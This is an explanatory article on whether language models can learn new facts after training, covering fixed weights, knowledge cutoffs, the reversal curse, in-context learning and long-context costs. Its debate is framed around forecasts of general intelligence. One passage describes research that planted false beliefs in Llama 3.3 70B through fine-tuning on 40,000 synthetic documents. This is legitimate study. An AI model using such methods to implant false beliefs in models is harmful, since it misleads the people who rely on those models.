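# Whether language models can learn new facts after training, and what this means for claims that general intelligence is near

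## How a language model comes to hold facts, and what is fixed when training ends

A large language model is a computer program that continues a document or conversation by computing which pieces of text are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Text changes the model during training but not during ordinary use, so if someone corrects a chatbot every day for a year, the underlying model stays exactly as it was when it was released.

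Some commentators conclude from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be near. Definitions of AGI vary, but the term generally means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. People keep learning while they work, so a model that cannot do so looks to these commentators like a poor candidate for AGI. The strength of their argument depends on how models store information and what else models can draw on while in use.

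### How training puts a fact into the weights

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer words and punctuation marks. Four tokens cover about three words of English. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the computation again.

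The probabilities depend on the earlier tokens and on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The weights start out random, so the predictions are too. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books, computer code and other text. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program changes the weights to improve the predictions.

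Take an invented town, Dunmarsh, whose mayor is Harold Pym, and suppose that a newspaper article in the training data contains the words "the mayor of Dunmarsh, Harold Pym". When the computation reaches "Harold", the model gives "Pym" (treat it as a single token) a probability of, say, 0.02. The training program scores this with a quantity called the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next:

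L(θ) = −ln p(next token | earlier tokens; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together. A probability of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The program then works out, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. These rates together make up the gradient, ∇L, and gradient descent is the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that keeps the steps short. The weights shift a little in the direction that would have made "Pym" more probable. (In practice each step averages over many passages at once.) A single step does hardly anything. But if council minutes, election results and further articles repeat the name, the probability may climb to 0.9, where the loss is about 0.1, and a user who asks for the mayor of Dunmarsh will probably get the right name.

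The model holds the fact about Dunmarsh in the combined effect of many weights, not as an entry in a table. The same weights help to predict text on other subjects. This overlap causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on new data.

Pretraining produces a model that will continue any sort of text, helpful or not. Developers then turn it into an assistant through later stages called post-training. One is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of output they prefer more likely. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that the company spent about six months after GPT-4's pretraining on fine-tuning it to be safer and easier to use.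 Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it can also add or disturb facts. When the developer is satisfied, it saves the weights in a file and releases the model.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Coverage is already thin in the last months before the cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a developer's summary of a model and its limits), gives March 2026 as the cutoff but states that in some domains the model's knowledge may end in January 2025.

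### A fact that arrives too late

Suppose Joan Petrie defeats Harold Pym for mayor of Dunmarsh in October 2026. If a resident then asks a model with a June cutoff who the mayor is, the model will name Pym.

The resident then types that Petrie won the election and asks for a letter to the mayor. The model addresses the letter to Joan Petrie. Her name is now in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far, and it raises the probability of "Petrie" at the right places in the reply. This is called in-context learning. The text changes what the model does, but the weights stay the same because no program has computed a loss or taken a gradient step. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that praising the model in a chat doesn't change the weights either.

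The next day the resident opens a new chat. Its context window does not contain yesterday's conversation and the weights have not changed, so the answer is Pym again.

A chatbot product can still save a note about Petrie and put it back into the context window at the start of the next chat. Transformer describes Claude's apparent memory of its users this way, as information in a separate database. A web search could also fetch the election result. Both are forms of external memory, meaning that the fact is stored outside the model, which can use it only when a program adds it to the context window. The weights themselves will make Petrie the most likely answer only if a developer trains them on text about her, probably while making a successor. Even then, a small town's election may produce too few documents for the model to learn her name.

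The weights stay fixed partly because of how companies run these models. In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied in a comment preserved in Willison (2024) that the model is a static file loaded by tens of thousands of identical servers. If one person's chat could rewrite that file, it would change the model for everyone. Transformer considers frozen weights a good thing for now, because hostile users could otherwise teach a model racism and even well-meaning users could erode its original training. Developers therefore choose to keep the weights fixed, although further gradient steps are mathematically possible.

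### What GPT-4's makers and first testers said

Much of the debate about learning after training goes back to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. "GPT-4-class" soon became a loose label for other companies' models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, that did about as well on the common tests of the time. The label referred only to a level of performance, not to how a model worked inside, and that level is low by the standards of late 2026.

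OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that GPT-4 did not learn from experience and generally lacked knowledge of events after September 2021, when the great majority of its pretraining data ended. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, says the report set a precedent because OpenAI published the model's benchmark gains together with its weaknesses: invented facts, a short context window, and no learning after deployment.

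*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a long study of an early version of GPT-4 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, became famous for claiming that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, still incomplete form of AGI. Its working definition of intelligence, taken from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, includes the ability to learn quickly and to learn from experience. GPT-4 clearly fell short on learning from experience, and Bubeck and colleagues listed this ability among the things a more general system would need. They wrote that the model kept nothing from one session to the next, that its context window held only about 8,000 tokens, and that it had no mechanism for absorbing new information or feedback after training. A developer could fine-tune it on new data, but this risked making it worse at other things or fitting the new examples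 too narrowly. Because training runs come at intervals, the model would often be out of date.

These remarks describe how the system worked. Bubeck and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 could acquire facts in different ways, and at least the length of the context window has changed greatly since.

### The models of late 2026

Released models still have fixed weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for software developers, states that each model name refers to one snapshot, that the company does not update that snapshot's weights, and that an updated version gets a new name. Users sometimes notice a difference in a model whose weights are the same, which Anthropic attributes to the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers or the code that picks tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists a named snapshot with a single knowledge cutoff, and Transformer describes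 frozen weights as the general rule for leading models once they are in use.

The delay between a model's data cutoff and its release has shortened. GPT-4 was released about a year and a half after its cutoff. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists a release date of 9 June 2026 and a cutoff in January. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a release date of 1 September for that model's successor, with a cutoff in June. Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists a June cutoff for the current version, Fable 5.2, and for the three smaller models listed with it.

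| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | March 2023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 |

Context windows have grown even more. The Claude models in the table take a million tokens and GPT-6 Astra slightly more, over a hundred times as many as Bubeck and colleagues had.

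Developers now release successors every few months, and sometimes sooner. Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra came a little under two months after OpenAI's previous family of models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists six other general-purpose Pro or Flash versions between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The dates show when the company published or last updated each card.

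However, a new model does not always contain newer facts. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1, though it came out more than two months later. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for three models in a row, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The resident of Dunmarsh who switches to the newest Claude model in December 2026 will still read that Harold Pym is mayor, unless the chatbot looks it up.

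The pattern makes sense if developers repeat the expensive part of training less often than they release models. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, an undated blog post, says that the large companies retrain the base model about once a year and do quick rounds of post-training in between. The dates above fit that only loosely, since Anthropic's cutoff moved twice within a year, from August 2025 to January 2026 and then to June. A developer can also move a cutoff without starting from random weights, by continuing to pretrain an existing model on newer text mixed with some of the old. Either way, the developer must schedule a large pretraining run. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to work on safeguards, as CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed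 limit' on AI* reported. The delay also postpones anything that model will learn in pretraining about the autumn of 2026.

### From fixed weights to a forecast

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience without losing earlier ones, a "huge huge problem" for language models. He considered it a major bottleneck to general intelligence and did not expect researchers to remove it within the next few years. Fifteen months later, the headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* included the words "Now in the AGI era", about a model with fixed weights. Patel's view and the headline contradict each other, at least if general intelligence means the same thing in both.

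People usually put the sceptical case in a sentence or two, and so leave several of its steps unstated. Written out, it needs five premises:

1. The weights of a language model do not change while it is in use.
2. The context window and external memory are no adequate substitute for changing them.
3. Developers cannot write new knowledge into the weights reliably and without loss of old knowledge.
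4. General intelligence requires lasting learning from experience.
5. No method that supplies such learning will be ready soon.

Therefore, general intelligence is not near.

The conclusion follows only if "soon" and "near" cover the same period, and Patel's "next few years" is a natural reading of both. Together, the first three premises imply that present models have no good route to lasting learning. The fourth is that general intelligence requires such learning, and the fifth is that nobody will supply it in time. Rejecting any one of the five blocks the argument, although general intelligence might still be far off for some other reason. For example, if good notes and a million-token context window served a working model as well as altered weights would, premise 1 could stay true forever without preventing general intelligence.

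Premise 1 is also the easiest to accept, since Anthropic publishes it as a guarantee to customers. But it describes a practice rather than a technical limit. Gradient descent works the same way after a model is released as before, so a company could train its model every night on the day's conversations. Premise 3 concerns whether the model would learn something from this or mainly lose some of what it had already learned.

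## What it takes to have learned a fact

Suppose a developer does train its model overnight on the news that Joan Petrie is mayor of Dunmarsh. Whether the model has learned the fact by morning depends on what "learned" means. It could mean passing any of seven tests:

1. Repeating the fact. Given "The mayor of Dunmarsh, Joan", the model continues with "Petrie".
2. Answering a paraphrase. Asked who holds the top job at Dunmarsh town hall, it names Petrie.
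3. Answering in reverse. Asked which town Joan Petrie runs, it names Dunmarsh.
4. Combining the fact with other knowledge. If another document says that Petrie is a vet, the model can give the profession of Dunmarsh's mayor.
5. Revising beliefs that depend on the fact. It stops suggesting that Mayor Pym should open the new library.
6. Keeping the fact through later learning. It still names Petrie after training on next month's news.
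7. Having the fact in a new session. It names Petrie in a chat where nobody has mentioned her.

A model can pass some of these and fail others. When the resident typed the election result into a chat, the model could use it in many ways, but only in that chat. A model can also recite a sentence in every new chat and still be unable to answer a question about it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, produced this failure on purpose. They generated six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small models on them from scratch. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When the models were trained on five versions of each biography, reworded and with the sentences shuffled,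 accuracy rose to 96.6%. With only one version, the model had linked a person's employer to all the sentences before it, and could not recall the employer from the name alone. Training on varied versions linked the employer directly to the name. For Petrie, then, five differently worded articles may work better than one article copied many times.

Large models have read about most well-known facts in many wordings, and paraphrase gives them little trouble. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They define two grades of possession, where g(q) is the share of a model's answers to question q that are right:

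- the model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one prompt that reproduces the original passage up to the fact;
- the model knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for every one of four questions, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse, each pair in different words.

The strongest models encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps, they did not know between a quarter and a third of them. Asking a question in reverse made a significant difference, but rewording it did not.

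### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The training data also included 30 facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The test questions used new wording.

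| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested on reversing facts it had learned name first, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than another invented celebrity's name. Changing the training settings, the size of the data set, or the family of models did not help. But when the researchers put the statement in the prompt, even the smallest version of GPT-3 reversed it almost every time. The models could make the inference from text in the prompt but not from what they had stored in training.

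The loss function may explain this. Training on "the mayor of Dunmarsh is Joan Petrie" raises the probability of "Petrie" after "Dunmarsh", but no term in the loss rewards a higher probability of "Dunmarsh" after "Petrie". People also find backward recall harder, as when reciting the alphabet from Z to A, but Berglund and colleagues knew of no human effect as stark.

A fair reversal test has to invert the relation, not just swap the words. If Petrie is a vet, that doesn't mean a given vet is Petrie, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that some apparent reversal questions therefore have no valid answer.

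In the best-known results from 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals.

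Three years later, the basic result still holds for ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, scored close to 0% on reversed questions. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen fine-tuned the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash on Berglund's celebrities, and it failed even with 16 attempts per question. They then trained it to reason by guessing and checking. Given a description, the model recalled one name after another, retrieved each person's description in the direction it had learned, and stopped when one matched. It answered some questions correctly this way, but far fewer than when the facts were in its context window.

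Other remedies change the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while leaving names intact. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a small model's score from near zero to about 50% by changing the fine-tuning data. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that exposure to both orders nearly removes the gap, which suggests that the cause is word order rather than difficulty with inverse relations. Coda-Forno and colleagues added a copy of each sentence with the name blanked out, so that the model had to predict the name from the description. Gemma then reached 45% on the invented celebrities, but its internal states for a fact and its reverse were no more alike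 than those for unrelated facts, so it seems to have stored two facts where a person would store one.

The reversal curse is much weaker in everyday use of recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer 82.9% in the original order and 74% in reverse. Written reasoning cut the difference from nine points to two. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the model had stored the link but had trouble producing the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps because recalling related facts first makes the right one easier to reach. But the facts tested came from Wikipedia, and most of those appear in many places and in both orders. A fact that a model might pick up after release, such as the result of a small-town election, is likely to appear in few places and in only one order, like the facts about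 Daphne Barrington.

### Joining facts and following their consequences

Models fail in a similar way when they have to combine two new facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented marriages and birthplaces, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact, but did no better than chance when asked where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps. They mostly succeeded when they could write them out. They could also answer immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or if they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. For example, a model trained on the fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. At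 least in models of that period, new facts were therefore easier to combine with old knowledge than with each other.

Revising dependent beliefs is harder to test because a fact has so many consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They set tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They compared a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to chosen weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 varied synthetic documents written as if the claim were true. The prompt and the fine-tuning both changed the model's code and estimates in the expected way, but the direct edit mostly did not. When a second model then argued against the claim over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while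 the fine-tuned model usually defended it unless the claim contradicted something as basic as the law of gravity.

Giving way is better when a claim is false, but the resident of Dunmarsh would not want a chatbot to drop a true report about Petrie because someone insisted on Pym. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept facts from its prompt. It did better than a model with an ordinary prompt, but resisted push-back less well than models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a fact.

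### Facts, skills and continual learning

A fact can be stated in a sentence, and one question may be enough to check whether someone has learned it. A skill, such as drafting planning objections that Dunmarsh council will accept, is learned gradually and can be judged only from the work. Rules such as "always give the plot number" can convey part of the skill, but someone who has memorised every such rule may still write poor objections. So a system that passed all seven tests for a million facts might have learned no new skill.

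Continual learning covers both, and the blog post *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reserves the term for systems that keep improving throughout their existence. This takes more than memory, which is storing and retrieving records. A database of every past chat has a nearly perfect memory but never gets better at anything. It also takes more than knowledge updating, which is replacing Pym with Petrie when the facts change. A continual learner should also build on what it knows, as a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. The post describes this as the weakest point of current language models, which have trained on enormous numbers of tasks but still do not learn a new field as efficiently as one might hope.

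Sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per example, is separate from continual learning. A model can pick up a fact about Petrie from one sentence in a chat, but it loses the fact when the chat ends. Slocum and colleagues needed tens of thousands of documents to plant one claim firmly, but the claim then stayed in the weights. Learning within a chat is therefore sample-efficient but not continual. If a company generated thousands of documents about every new fact and trained a model on them without losing old knowledge, it would have a continual learner with very poor sample efficiency.

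### Otto's notebook

A chatbot that saves a note that Petrie is mayor has her name available in every new session, although its weights never change. Has it learned who the mayor is, or does it only look her up? Philosophers debated much the same question about people in the 1990s.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook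 wrongly says 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there. Two copies of one model whose notes named different mayors of Dunmarsh would differ in the same way, and each would address a letter to the mayor named in its own notes.

One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga could lose her memory for an evening by drinking too much. Another is that Otto has to see the page, whereas Inga just remembers. They answer that this assumes the notebook lies outside Otto's mind, which is the point in dispute. Critics have also argued that ink on paper has meaning only because people read it, while brain states have meaning of their own. A further objection is that notebooks and human memory work too differently for a science of the mind to group them together. The philosopher Brie Gertler finds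 the claim that a notebook can hold someone's beliefs more contentious than the claim that a calculator someone always carries can be part of how that person thinks.

Clark and Chalmers argue that people ought to use "belief" so that it covers Otto, because it then explains more. They don't insist that everyday English already uses the word this way. They consider his case clear because he rarely acts without consulting the notebook, can easily get at the information in it, accepts that information automatically, and endorsed it when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary.

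If Clark and Chalmers are right, the thing that learns is the model together with its notes and the software that fetches them. A note that the software inserts into every chat meets the conditions of constant use and easy access. Web search meets them less well because a model may answer without searching, and Clark and Chalmers themselves doubted that the internet would qualify for most people. Even a good note may not meet the condition of automatic acceptance, since prompted models readily gave up their claims under argument. If the critics are right, the model has learned nothing and better notes would not change that, though the critics can still agree that the letter reaches Joan Petrie.

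### A diary and a nightly training run

Two hypothetical assistants work at the town hall. One has fixed weights and rereads a complete diary of its past work before every answer. The other has no diary, but its developer trains it every night on the day's events. The table shows their likely results on the fact about Petrie, assuming that the whole diary fits in the context window and that the model reads it well.

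| Test | Rereads a diary | Trains every night |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating | Yes | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Yes | If the training text is varied |
| Reverse | Yes | If the text has both orders |
| Combining | Yes | More reliably with written reasoning |
| Revising | Yes, but may give way if challenged | After enough varied text |
| Later learning | Yes, the entry stays in the diary | At risk |
| New session | Yes | Yes |

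In ordinary speech, only the assistant that trains every night learns, because the weights of the one that keeps a diary never change. Yet the assistant with the diary does better on most of the tests. *Latent learning* (2025) argues for using both training and retrieval, because a question that a model generally can't answer from its trained weights becomes easier when the original episode is in its context window.

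Two people could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about whether the diary reader has learned that Petrie is mayor. Their dispute would be about the word "learn", and no experiment could settle it. But they might also disagree about what the system can do. One might predict that after a year of entries the diary reader will still draft planning objections like a beginner, while the other expects it to match a clerk with a year's practice. The council could find out who is right by giving it the work.

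Either disagreement can be about premise 2 of the sceptical argument, the claim that the context window and external memory are no adequate substitute for changing the weights. Someone who defines lasting learning as a change in the weights makes this premise true by definition. Premise 4 then becomes the stronger claim that a system with fixed weights could never be generally intelligent, however well it did the clerk's job.

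## Learning within the context window

When the resident of Dunmarsh types that Joan Petrie won the election, a chatbot can use her name in its next sentence, even though it was never trained on her. It does this through attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens in the context window. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design that alternates attention with other computations over dozens of layers.

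### How attention carries a fact forward

Inside the model, a list of numbers called a vector represents each token. In an attention layer, the model multiplies this vector by three matrices of weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what information the token can supply, and the value is the information itself. For the token at position i, the layer computes

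output(i) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₜ exp(qᵢ·kₜ/√d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query and key. The sums cover position i and all earlier positions. The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query at i matches the key at j. Dividing by the sum makes the shares aᵢⱼ add up to 1.

Suppose the chat contains the sentence "The new mayor of Dunmarsh is Joan Petrie". In an early layer, attention at "Petrie" can give large shares to "mayor" and "Dunmarsh", so the vector at that position comes to represent the mayor of Dunmarsh as well as a surname. A later layer computes a key and a value from this vector. After the model writes "Dear Mayor", the query at "Mayor" matches the key at "Petrie". If the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d are 4 for "Petrie" and 1 and 0 for two other tokens, the shares are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The output is mostly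 the value at "Petrie", which the remaining layers turn into a high probability for her name. A real model spreads these steps over many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own matrices.

The matrices come from training and do not change during the chat. In effect, pretraining has taught the model a general procedure for finding and using relevant text, which works even on names that did not appear in its training data. Only the keys and values are new. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) describes them as part of a state that the frozen model recomputes on each pass. A new chat starts without them, so the model no longer has access to the fact. Software could save them to disk and load them the next day, so the forgetting comes from how companies run chatbots, not from attention itself.

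### The same facts in context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with putting the same facts in its prompt. One dataset had 3,600 training examples about the invented celebrities from the reversal-curse experiment. The model had to match a description to one of four names after seeing only sentences that put the name first. With the examples in its prompt, it scored almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always favoured names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

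The gap between context and fine-tuning was smaller in a richer test. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Putting articles in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning for reversed facts and for simple deductions, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals. But it helped very little when the articles gave only one fact about a category, and the fine-tuned model now got some reversals right, perhaps because other articles supported the same conclusion. The prompt held only an eighth of the articles, since longer prompts caused interference. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some of the deductions from context than after fine-tuning, so the advantage of context depends on how well the model uses it.

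Learning from context also looked less impressive in a preliminary experiment where the model had to learn a skill, an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. With a handful of examples, putting them in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on them. But adding more examples to the prompt barely helped, while fine-tuning kept improving. If this holds for office work, the assistant with the diary might quickly become passable at the job and then stop improving.

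In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found a similar gap for facts. They invented 75 news items (for example, that a sprinter called Andres Patel had run 100 metres in 9.50 seconds) and wrote five questions about the consequences of each. Models from the open Qwen2.5 family with at least 3 billion weights answered well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. For the larger models, training on questions and answers they had written about each item nearly closed the gap in mathematics and coding.

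However, the model learned almost nothing when the news item came before the question in the same training conversation. This is probably because the model already gives the right answer a high probability when the item is in context, so the loss is small and a gradient step hardly changes the weights. A company that trained its model every night on raw chats could have the same problem, because people usually state a fact before they rely on it.

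*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) examined the internals of three models of 7 to 8 billion weights to find the cause of the gap. After fine-tuning on a changed fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, the models recalled it 97 to 100% of the time. But when they could not write out their reasoning, they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that needed a further step, such as who the head of state of that person's country is, compared with just over half when the questions drew on their original knowledge.

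The models worked out the second step from their internal vector for "that person's country", starting in the middle layers. Fine-tuning had left this vector about as far from the one for Japan as before. When Shi replaced only this vector with the one the model computes when it reads "Japan" in an ordinary sentence, one model's accuracy rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Reading a word in context therefore puts the fact in a form that later steps can use, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. When Shi added this vector as a target in training, the models answered 62 to 71% of the questions correctly, so facts stored in weights can be more flexible than they usually are.

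In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026), several models took a small gradient step after each stretch of text they read, which lowered their loss by 5 to 8% over a book. Saka then cut the text to fit a short window and asked about the whole document. On eight benchmarks, the updated weights recovered none of the accuracy lost by cutting the text. The steps had tuned the model to the document's vocabulary and style without storing its facts. After training directly on factual statements, the model recalled 30% of them in a chat, compared with 80% when the statements were in the prompt. This training also lowered its score on a school mathematics test by 36 to 38 points. Saka deliberately used a simple recipe, so more careful training may do better.

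*Latent learning* compares language models to rats in old maze experiments. Rats that were not hungry ignored the food, but when the experimenters put them back hungry, they rushed to it. Models can reuse text in their context about as flexibly as the rats reused what they had learned about the maze, but they usually can't do this with what they learned in training.

### What a long context costs

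A model would waste enormous effort if it recomputed every earlier key and value for each new token. The software instead keeps them in the memory of the processor that runs the model, in a store called the key-value cache. Its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value stored for each token, and the head dimension is the length of each. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, per token. A million tokens take about 330 gigabytes, which is more than four of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold.

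Six months of an employee's reading would take far more memory. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for six hours and forty minutes a day covers 96,000 words, or 12 million in 125 working days. That is roughly 16 million tokens. The cache alone would be about 5 terabytes, enough to fill 66 H100s. Few people read that much, but the estimate also leaves out everything an employee hears, sees and does.

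Making the whole model bigger adds relatively little to the cache. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (Zweiger, Fu et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-235B needs only about 30% more cache per token than Qwen3-4B, though it has about 60 times as many weights. The design of the attention layers matters more. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key and one value, so the model in the example needs only 8 key-value heads instead of perhaps 64. In sliding-window layers, attention covers only recent tokens, so their part of the cache stops growing. Gemma 3 12B has five such layers for every full one. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers that the model updates as it reads. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models use it in three of every four blocks.

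| Design, at 2 bytes per number | Growing cache per token | 16 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, 64 key-value heads | 2.6 MB | 42 TB |
| 80 layers, 8 key-value heads | 0.33 MB | 5.2 TB |
| The same, with linear attention in three of four layers | 0.08 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 MB | 3.1 TB |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.07 MB | 1.0 TB |

The table inside a linear-attention layer behaves much like a small set of weights that changes during use. Saka found that gradient steps improved models with such layers by less than 1%, apparently because the layers already adapt to the document. But each new chat starts with a fresh table, so this adaptation lasts no longer than an ordinary cache.

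Companies differ in whether they pass this cost on to customers. Willison noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had begun charging its standard rate per token across the full million-token window for two of its models, while OpenAI still charged more for prompts above 272,000 tokens and Google for prompts above 200,000.

### How accuracy falls with length

Memory is only part of the difficulty. Models also often use a long text less well than a short one. Chroma's *Context Rot* reported this decline in 18 models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 generation, even on tasks as simple as copying repeated words.

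*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements since then, testing 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. On average, a model's mean score over the whole range was 24% lower than its mean score over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7. Part of the fall occurred because some models had windows shorter than a million tokens and received cut-down texts. Longer texts reduced scores for finding a particular passage much more than scores for picking up a pattern from many examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding specific passages dropped from 85 to 50, but its score for sorting items into categories, after it had seen many labelled examples in the prompt, was still 98.

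Models have since quickly become better at finding passages. A common test puts eight similar requests in a long conversation and has the model reproduce the reply to one of them. At 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and its successor GPT-5.5 scored 74.0% (CodingFleet, 2026). By October, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had reached 98.1% (AnotherWrapper, *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*). But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, down from 76% for Opus 4.6.

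Reasoning over information in a long text is harder for models than locating it. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did well on texts of about 128,000 tokens, but every model's score collapsed when the questions became more demanding. *CL-bench* (2026) requires models to learn new knowledge from a supplied text and apply it. The best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. The newest models still struggle with long medical records. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a pass rate of 43.9% and GPT-6 Astra 41.7%. These scores may reflect the difficulty of the medicine as much as the length of the records, and the benchmark has no short version for comparison.

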